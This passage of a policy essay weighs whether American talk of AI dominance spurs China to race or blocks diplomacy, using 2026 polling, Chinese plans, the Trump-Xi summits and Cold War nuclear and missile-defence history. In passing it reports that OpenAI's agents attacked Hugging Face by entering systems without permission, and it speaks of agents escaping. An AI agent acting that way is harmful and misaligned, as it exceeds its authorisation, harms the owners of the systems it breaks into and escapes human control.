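The last row gives the clearest evidence of a wording effect, because the same people answered the same question. The group calls the change "a 14% increase", which presumably means 14 percentage points. Talk of a Chinese threat can therefore increase American support for going faster, which is the domestic effect that Abiri fears. Two thirds of respondents still did not choose the fastest option, and some of those who changed their answer may have given the one they thought the pollster wanted.

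People's beliefs about who is ahead in AI also affect these answers. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Epoch AI's measurements, however, show Chinese models months behind American ones. Someone who thinks China is already ahead gives up little by accepting rules that might end America's lead, so the majority in the Change Research poll may be less willing to sacrifice that lead than it appears.

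Sponsors also affect which questions people hear. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI, paid for the March 2026 poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) dealt with this problem better than most by pairing most options with the strongest objection and asking several questions in more than one form. Its 1,007 likely voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which can miss some kinds of voter even after weighting.

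American politicians therefore have more room to soften their language about China than the advocates' speeches imply. Advocates may need to talk about winning to persuade Congress, but most voters seem willing to accept slower development without such talk. They are much more sceptical about an agreement with Beijing. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats. A president who wanted such limits would probably have to show voters how inspectors could catch China cheating.

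## What China has said and done

Critics expect Chinese officials to react to American talk of dominance, and those officials have left a public record of plans, spending and negotiations since 2017. The record is hard to interpret because Beijing publishes its plans but seldom its internal papers. American speeches, chip rules and new models have also often come within a few months of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Putting the main steps in date order at least rules out some explanations.

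| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | | State Council aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| September–October 2022 | Sullivan asks for the largest possible lead; Washington restricts chips | |
| April 2023 | | Politburo tells officials to pay attention to general AI |
| May 2024 | | Beijing sets up its third and largest chip fund |
| June–November 2024 | Aschenbrenner, Amodei and a congressional commission call for a lead or a race | Xi and Biden agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
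| December 2024 | Washington tightens chip controls | Beijing bans exports of three critical minerals to the United States |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| July 2025 | White House publishes the Action Plan | Premier Li Qiang presents a plan for global AI governance |
| August 2025 | | State Council issues guidelines for AI Plus |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | |
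| March 2026 | | Five-Year Plan mentions general AI |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for pacing and tighter restrictions | Xi agrees with Trump to an AI dialogue |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips | Beijing threatens countermeasures; Xi hosts Trump |

### Plans and money

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced its goal of leading in AI by 2030 five years before Sullivan's speech, and Americans noticed at once. Transformer quotes a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". The Chinese plan may itself have been a response to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's Sputnik moment. If he is right, a demonstration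 of AI spurred Beijing before anyone in Washington had announced a bid for dominance.

If the October 2022 controls changed Chinese policy, the change would most likely show in chip funding, which the state provides mainly through a series of investment funds known as the Big Fund. According to company registration records, the 2014 fund was 139 billion yuan, the 2019 fund 204 billion and the May 2024 fund 344 billion (about $47 billion). Each fund was larger than the last, by 47 per cent in 2019 and 69 per cent in 2024. If the 2024 increase had also been 47 per cent, the newest fund would have reached about 300 billion yuan, so the earlier trend leaves only about 44 billion, an eighth of the fund, unexplained.

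That estimate is crude because it leaves out tax breaks, provincial money and bank loans. Its baseline is also imperfect, since Washington had already restricted Huawei's access to American suppliers when Beijing set up the 2019 fund. But the estimate is consistent with Anthropic's point that China's drive for chip independence is older than the controls, and also with the controls having enlarged that drive. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, to concentrate resources on basic software and on high-end chips, which Washington had been restricting.

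DeepSeek's R1 model owed little to any state plan. A hedge fund started by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed its work. Beijing's interest grew afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The bank's announcement came within days of the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on American data centres. A state bank is unlikely to design a five-year programme in a few days, so this one was probably planned before Stargate was launched, though the timing makes it look like a reply.

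In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, suggest that the Chinese government was instead encouraged by success at home. Chinese companies matched leading Western models in 2024, first with Zhipu's GLM-4 and then with DeepSeek's V3, and the government responded by pushing harder for businesses to adopt AI.

The White House published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later Li presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calling for global solidarity and shared technical standards. This is the closest match in the dates but one of the least informative, because officials could hardly have written and cleared the Chinese plan in three days, and the conference takes place every summer. The contrast in tone helped Beijing, but the Chinese plan can't have been a response to the American one.

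The State Council's guidelines for AI Plus, a programme for putting AI to use throughout the economy, were issued a month later. They are more useful evidence because ministries and provinces have to carry them out. The targets are for adoption of new AI devices and software agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the guidelines. The most urgent priorities were economic growth and an ageing population, and they might have been much the same if the White House had never mentioned dominance.

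### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. In an earlier version, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies. He and Loke accept that the United States and China will be rivals in AI, and dispute only that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first.

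Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The National Development and Reform Commission, which drafts economic plans, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. No country wins a race for a technology like electricity, and one that adopts it a year late is a little poorer for that year. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American who finds it in a Chinese document may read more into it than the writer meant.

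According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers see today's systems as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. Some prominent scientists agree. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. A government that shared their view would fund robots before very large language models.

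Transformer adds that a serious state programme to build AGI would require pooling the country's computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do this. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence that China is not racing, since American companies are racing even though Washington has not pooled its computing power either.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. Transformer argues that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. It notes that Zhipu raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to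 spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, though that is still far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres.

Wu's speech came two months after the White House promised dominance, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. His company, Alibaba, sells cloud computing, and by then American companies were already using the same word as Wu to attract investors. Liu Shaoshan complained that grand claims raise Anthropic's valuation, and the same complaint applies to Alibaba.

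The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has highlighted the views of Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book about China's engineering state. Wang thinks Chinese laboratories are doggedly pursuing American ones and would probably follow closely if the Americans reached superintelligence. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right. A country can decline to race while its companies stay near enough to the front to start racing later, and Washington might have little time to notice the change.

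The two readings differ most over why China has held back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less money. If scarcity is the reason, Anthropic could claim that export controls are keeping China out of the race and that loosening them would bring it in. If Chinese leaders instead do not believe that AGI is near, the controls are not restraining them, and persuading them otherwise could do real harm.

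Beijing's treatment of the H200 helps decide between these explanations. When Trump allowed sales of the chip, which was better than anything Huawei could supply in quantity, Beijing steered companies away from it. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many as it could get. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that in November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing Chinese orders as few while China built its own chips. Fear that Washington would cut off supply again explains part of this. But a leadership that expected the contest to end in two or three years would have accepted that risk, because dependence on Nvidia would not matter afterward.

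This is probably the best piece of evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but it covers only what the leadership has wanted so far. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that only Washington appeared to be promoting the idea of a superintelligence race.

### Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was a statement with almost no government action behind it, since a company executive wrote it and no new rule came with it. The next day Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, responded with interviews and counted 12 mentions of China in the essay.

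Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, called Amodei's remarks "inappropriate", "hostile" and "groundless". He also called them contradictory, because Amodei asks Washington to hold China back while saying that slowing AI worldwide will eventually need China's cooperation. Amodei would answer that a country in a weak position is more likely to cooperate, but a Chinese negotiator would probably make the same point as Xiang. Xiao Qian and Liu, who once worked with Amodei, mostly blamed commercial interests.

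The experts quoted in the article speak for themselves, not for the government. Their comments may still be more useful than an official's, because a ministry objecting to a blog post would probably not reveal its plans. No one in the article said China should spend more, speed up or refuse to talk. Liu said the two countries could compete while agreeing on safety rules, and that mature governance means keeping humans in control whoever develops the technology. Xiang called for dialogue and joint assessment of risks. State newspapers choose whom they quote, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing was willing to send abroad than of what its planners concluded.

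China's commerce ministry complained of "technological hegemony" when it rejected an American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan's article presented the complaint as the ministry's answer to Amodei's essay, but Global Times dates the statement to the Wednesday before, 9 September. The episode therefore shows Chinese officials inferring a hostile motive, as the security dilemma predicts, but from an accusation that directly concerned their companies. Global Times reported no official reaction to the essay.

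Part of the coverage does support the critics. Xiang thought Amodei's position reflected the views of some American officials, and Global Times supported Xiang's reading by citing Bessent's remark that keeping the lead over China is critical. A private citizen's essay alarms a rival more when officials are saying similar things.

### Whether hostile words have stopped talks

If the foreclosure claim is right, harsh statements should prevent talks from opening, or cause them to stall or collapse. Each of these happened occasionally before 2026, but seldom because of harsh statements.

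In November 2023, a year after Washington announced that it wanted the largest possible lead, Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they produced no joint document. In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. On 16 November, in Peru, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was modest, since neither country wanted to hand the decision to a machine, but both governments published it. They made it two years into the chip controls and three days before the congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

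The United States was the more reluctant party in 2025. At the Paris summit in February, China signed the joint declaration on AI, and the American and British governments did not. On the sidelines, Chinese researchers and policy specialists launched an association for AI safety, with government support, as a counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke name three things that have weakened cooperation since:

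- The international network of AI safety institutes did not include Chinese institutions.
- Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply.
- American experts say that export controls have made it harder to work with China on governance.

None of these is a speech. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also blame the winner-takes-all story of AGI for hampering global cooperation, but they give no example of talks that failed because of it.

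The best testimony for the foreclosure claim comes from the Shanghai conference of July 2025. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant object to the opening line of the Action Plan, in which the White House declared a race for global dominance. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, passed on by Transformer, but the mechanism is believable. Even if Beijing takes no offence, a cautious official in a Chinese ministry could lose an argument to a colleague who quotes the White House.

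Falcucci suggested that harsh words could make cooperation harder for the country that uses them, and there is more evidence of this from the United States than from China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a Meta-funded advocacy group that had advertised against state AI laws said that legislators like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

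### The three summits of 2026

In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements to cut some tariffs, extend a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Amodei's essay appeared two weeks before the Washington meeting, and preparations for the meeting continued. By 21 September, China Daily had published *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua that described the economic and trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue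 amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in November, Xinhua's English report of Xi's remarks still used "artificial intelligence". If American vocabulary were drawing Beijing into a race for superintelligence, one might expect Chinese state media to have adopted the new term by then.

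Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) thought the incident channel was feasible but limited. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. For example, an American official who reports that an agent has escaped also reveals what American agents can do.

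On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said both countries would go on competing. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, closing a route that Amodei and Anthropic had asked it to close. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

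Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump to Shenzhen with unusual warmth. On 19 November he called for the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

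This seems to go further than the promise of 2024 because it covers all military decisions, but it is weaker in other respects. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen found that neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" is also loose enough to cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies.

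By late November neither government had reported a formal session of the dialogue, although the White House had promised one by then. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an article on the site Common Dreams, concluded after the September meeting that the summits had achieved little of substance on AI, and that still seemed about right two months later.

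This record contradicts the strict form of the foreclosure claim, because Beijing kept negotiating with Bessent after he called letting any nation but the United States set the global standard the real threat to AI safety. Chinese officials also seem to distinguish between American figures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they blamed the November curbs on divisions inside the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. It would be odd for them to treat a company executive's essay as the final word on American intentions.

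It is harder to judge the milder claim that the two sides would have agreed on more if Americans had talked less about winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, this is because the United States leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That supports Anthropic's argument for a longer lead. But Washington got its incident channel with a lead well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, so a long lead is not necessary for every agreement.

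At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That wish limited what Washington would offer, and it would have done so even if he had not stated it.

### Words, controls and capability

Of China's actions, its responses to export controls are the easiest to attribute, because Beijing names the cause and acts fast. On 2 December 2024 Washington tightened its chip rules, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals with military and electronic uses. It later suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. Its reaction to the rules of November 2026 got as far as a threat. These are retaliations in a trade dispute, however, and a ban on gallium exports does not make Chinese laboratories train their models faster. The link between controls and chip funding is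 weaker, as the size of the Big Fund suggests.

American capability has probably had a larger effect on Chinese AI than either controls or rhetoric. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following April the Politburo told officials to pay attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays were still more than a year away, so they cannot have prompted this instruction. Capability can also spur a rival in ways other than fear. In a post for Lawfare, critics of the race argue that racing ahead often speeds up the competitors behind. ChinaTalk's image of a cyclist in the leader's slipstream suggests much the same. This would happen whatever American executives said.

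More capable AI also seems to have helped diplomacy. The incident channel came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Triolo expects the two governments to report cases like this, in which an agent enters systems without permission. Nobody has shown that the attack led to the agreement, but it gave both sides a danger to discuss that was not a weapon of either country.

No Chinese state programme to build superintelligence had become visible by November 2026, two years after the commission's proposal and 16 months after the Action Plan, although this is where critics expect American talk of superintelligence to have the most effect. A secret programme is possible, but Huawei makes so few advanced chips that a large project would have to take them from companies that are already short, and those companies would notice. A programme could also still be at an early stage,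 since budgets move slowly and it might begin with a single phrase in a Five-Year Plan. So far, though, the talk has not produced a crash programme. We would need to see Chinese planners' private papers to know whether it has made them more suspicious.

One episode comes close to isolating the effect of words from that of policy. In July 2025 Washington softened its policy by agreeing to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators began to discourage companies from buying the chip. Regulators were also worried about the H20's security and wanted to help Huawei, so Lutnick may only have strengthened a decision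 they already favoured.

If Lutnick's words did matter, their effect only partly fits the acceleration claim. Chinese companies that buy fewer Nvidia chips have less computing power for a year or two, but their orders from Huawei help China make better chips later. His insult would therefore have slowed China down if superintelligence arrives by 2028, but sped it up if the contest lasts 20 years.

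## Nuclear and missile-defence precedents

Historians can read many Soviet papers from the Cold War because Russia declassified them after 1991. The papers show whether a Soviet decision came before or after an American announcement, and sometimes what reason officials gave in private. Historians don't yet have similar access to what Chinese planners wrote to one another about American talk of dominance. The closest parallels to a bid for a decisive AI lead are the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, President Truman's order to continue work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and President Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence against missiles.

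### The atomic monopoly

Stalin had a bomb project, and spies inside the American one, before the United States revealed anything. In a 2018 interview with the Nuclear Museum, the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes how little the Soviet government did with what the spies sent.

| Date | What reached Moscow | What the Soviet government did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | A secret British report that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb | Nothing. The German army was nearing Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trick |
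| 1942 | News of German work on a bomb | Stalin ordered a small research project |
| From late 1944 | Details of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs | Beria took over the project. In May 1945 it asked for 400 more people at its main laboratory |
| July 1945 | Agents' forecasts of the first American test, and a remark by Truman | No new decree |
| 6 August 1945 | The destruction of Hiroshima | A crash programme, ordered on 20 August |

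The Soviets had known secretly about the atomic bomb for nearly four years, but this had led to little more than laboratory work. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, which added almost nothing to what the Soviets already knew. Pruitt, in History.com, quotes Truman as recalling that Stalin hoped the Americans would make "good use of it against the Japanese". The British foreign secretary remembered only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. According to the Nuclear Museum, some American officials had wanted to inform the Soviets to avoid needless antagonism, but Truman mainly wanted to strengthen his bargaining position. Three Soviet officials who were at the conference later wrote that Stalin resolved to speed up his own project because the Americans would use the bomb to shape the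 peace.

Stalin gave the order only after Hiroshima. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview for a television history series, Holloway explains that Stalin thought Japan was already beaten and took the bombing as an attempt to intimidate the Soviet Union. The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put a committee of nine, led by Beria, in charge of all atomic work and required him to organise more foreign spying on uranium and atomic bombs. Earlier that year about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, had worked on the project. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came two years later than the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had planned, but much sooner than most Americans expected.

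Stalin drastically accelerated the Soviet atomic bomb programme in response to a working American weapon and the message he saw in its use, rather than to a speech. If the pattern holds for AI, a startling demonstration by an American company would alarm Beijing much more than an essay predicting one.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb early and present it as a danger to everyone. Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began his book but had given it up by the end. He now thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman said, and might have taken even a friendly disclosure as a threat. He still thinks a franker statement at Potsdam would have been better, because it might have damaged relations between the United States and the Soviet Union less.

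The United States and the Soviet Union then failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and the way they failed matters for the AI proposals. Between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments discussed how to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but never what the bomb meant for them. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work, inspect everything else and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific and invited Soviet observers to watch.

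The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its industry to inspectors and stopped work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Aschenbrenner's offer to China follows the same order, since he would make it only after the United States had clearly won. An agreement before anybody has superintelligence would avoid part of this difficulty, because neither government would have to give up something the other lacked.

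The American atomic monopoly also counts against the claim that a lead brings favourable terms. During the four years it lasted, Stalin became harder to deal with. Holloway says Soviet policy had two priorities, to build a bomb and to deny Washington any diplomatic advantage from having one. Stalin believed that one concession would bring demands for more, so he made a point of not being intimidated. One result was his blockade of Berlin in 1948, which helped to bring about NATO.

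Advocates of an AI lead can answer that the early American nuclear lead was not a decisive strategic advantage. Stalin did not expect an American attack, and a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory found that even the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have been enough to win a war. Superintelligence might be far more powerful, but advocates who rely on this are assuming a degree of dominance that no country has ever had. Stalin's conduct also suggests that a rival will be stubborn throughout the years before the leader achieves it.

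A speech by Stalin in February 1946 helped convince Western governments, which were already worried, that relations with the Soviet Union would be very hard. He said that imperialism made future wars inevitable, and called for investment in heavy industry and science. Holloway thinks Stalin did not want a war and that Western governments read the speech as more warlike than it was.

### The hydrogen bomb

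Truman's announcement on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue is the strongest historical support for the acceleration claim, because it preceded a Soviet decision by only a few weeks and Beria cited the American programme in private. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The White House had revealed the first Soviet atomic test in September 1949. According to the Nuclear Museum's history of the debate, that news and the Communist victory in China soon afterwards frightened many Americans. The physicists who advised the government opposed the new bomb, partly on moral grounds. Truman went ahead despite their advice, but he did not talk about dominating anyone.

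Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1945, when spies first reported American interest in it. A small group of theorists began work in 1946. After Fuchs passed on more detail in 1948, the government set up two groups, and Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in one of them, came up with his own design. In the summer of 1949 a meeting at the weapons laboratory recommended going ahead. Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test, did not act on the recommendation.

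Beria acted as soon as he learned of Truman's decision. Within four days his committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb, according to *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996), a history by a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered work on two designs. In Holloway's summary, Beria's letter to Stalin said that the bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy was going to have it.

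Moscow sounded unconcerned in public. The week Beria's committee met, Moscow radio called the hydrogen bomb a myth meant to scare the faint-hearted, according to *American Atom Weapons*, a newspaper report of the time. So we can infer little about what Beijing is doing from its complaints or its public dismissals of American talk about AI.

Older accounts gave the announcement less weight. A *Research note* in the journal International Security observed that Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and attributed the Soviet choices to internal pressures. The Independent, reviewing Holloway's book, concluded that American restraint would not have stopped the arms race, because Soviet research was already advancing independently. Beria's letter shows that the first account was at least incomplete, but the second may still be right. The scientists were ready and the atomic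 test was over, so Beria might well have approved the project later in 1950 without any news from Washington. The announcement probably brought forward a programme that would have gone ahead anyway.

Two of the American advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. He did not, so nobody tested that approach. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. Patell and Guest's model of reassurance predicts the same distrust.

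Soviet officials paid surprisingly little attention to the bomb itself. In November 1952 the United States exploded a ten-megaton device, with 25 times the yield of the first Soviet thermonuclear test the following August. But Soviet officials did not know how strong the American explosion was, or even whether it was thermonuclear. In 1954 their aircraft collected radioactive debris from further American tests. Soviet scientists then arrived at a design like the American one, which they tested in November 1955. Beria had reacted more strongly to newspaper reports than to an explosion his scientists could not measure. If governments find AI just as hard to measure, American statements about it may influence them more than they otherwise would.

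### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations in December 1953. Under the plan, countries with nuclear materials would give some to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The United States later supplied research reactors and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote and check peaceful uses. Amodei takes this as a model for his coalition. Aschenbrenner points to a later version of the bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian technology.

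In both men's plans, a country or coalition that is clearly ahead makes the offer, but the United States had a smaller lead when it made its own. In 1946, while the country still had a nuclear monopoly, Congress passed a law that cut off atomic cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Eisenhower made his offer four years after the monopoly ended and four months after the first Soviet thermonuclear test. The United States still had perhaps ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so it was negotiating from strength, but it was also competing for the goodwill of other countries. On the Soviet side, Kurchatov pressed for serious papers at the first international conference on peaceful atomic energy, in Geneva in 1955.

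The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the advocates' account even less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together. By then the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles to match the American total. Both rivals wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they offered those countries a bargain. American power did help persuade allies such as West Germany that they did not need their own bombs. But in 2024 Amodei hoped that offering a share of AI's benefits would lead the main rival to give up competing, and the United States did not use the treaty's benefits that way.

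Holloway thinks efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been fairly successful, so the bargain behind them is worth copying for countries that are not in the race. But shared technology can be used for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Amodei wants coalition members to share chips freely, and a chip that runs a hospital's model can also run a military one. Under a plan closer to the nuclear precedent, Washington and Beijing would agree on rules for dangerous AI and then offer AI's benefits to everyone else.

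### Reagan's missile shield

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced research into a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars to its critics. He said the United States sought "neither military superiority nor political advantage", but Soviet leaders did not believe him. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike, so they concluded that Washington wanted to be able to attack without suffering retaliation. American intelligence analysts had reasoned in the same way about Soviet missile defences.

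Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet government's response to Reagan's missile-defence plan, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. At first the government did very little beyond protest. It proposed a ban on space weapons in August 1983, but that continued earlier Soviet efforts. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for that summer and autumn, none of them on Reagan's plan. The US programme was not formally established until 1984, and Soviet officials did not yet realise how big it would be.

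In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. Most of the projects were older than SDI, although the programmes looked like a copy of it. The space programme included the Mir space station and nearly every satellite under development. Weapons designers had used SDI to get more secure funding for what they already wanted to build. A government commission had meanwhile judged that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the designers kept lobbying. That December, Soviet officials told reporters that their country planned no Star Wars research of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*.

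SDI did the most harm at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles if Reagan would confine missile-defence testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Two days later the Soviet leadership asked its military and industry for ways to defeat an American shield. The proposals included missiles that burned out sooner or spun to spread the heat of a laser, better decoys, and simple anti-satellite weapons. Most of these used proven technology and cost little compared with the shield. By mid-1987 Soviet leaders were confident enough in them to stop insisting on limits to SDI. That December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut long-range weapons.

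Some Americans credit SDI with this outcome, arguing that Moscow gave in because it could not afford to compete. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, thinks SDI played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents suggest otherwise. The Soviet response consisted mostly of old projects and paper studies, so it probably added little to the strain on the economy. There is no sign that Moscow ever meant to trade its missiles for limits on SDI, and it was prepared to postpone cuts until Washington changed its mind. Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control. One adviser's papers cannot establish what Gorbachev feared, but they are better evidence than the American recollections that much of the earlier debate relied on.

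This is mixed evidence for the foreclosure claim. SDI probably delayed an agreement by about a year but did not prevent one, even though Reagan never gave up the plan. The Soviet Union resumed negotiations once its own experts had shown how to defeat the shield cheaply. Podvig also finds that SDI strengthened the people in Moscow who gained from confrontation, while negotiation gave their opponents an alternative to offer. In Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks heard a very similar complaint about American talk of dominance.

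The acceleration claim has stronger support over a longer period. In 1990 the Soviet Union tested a gliding warhead designed to get past a planned American missile shield. The shield was never built, but Russia tested the warhead again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new American missile-defence programme.

### Why governments treated a shared danger as a national one

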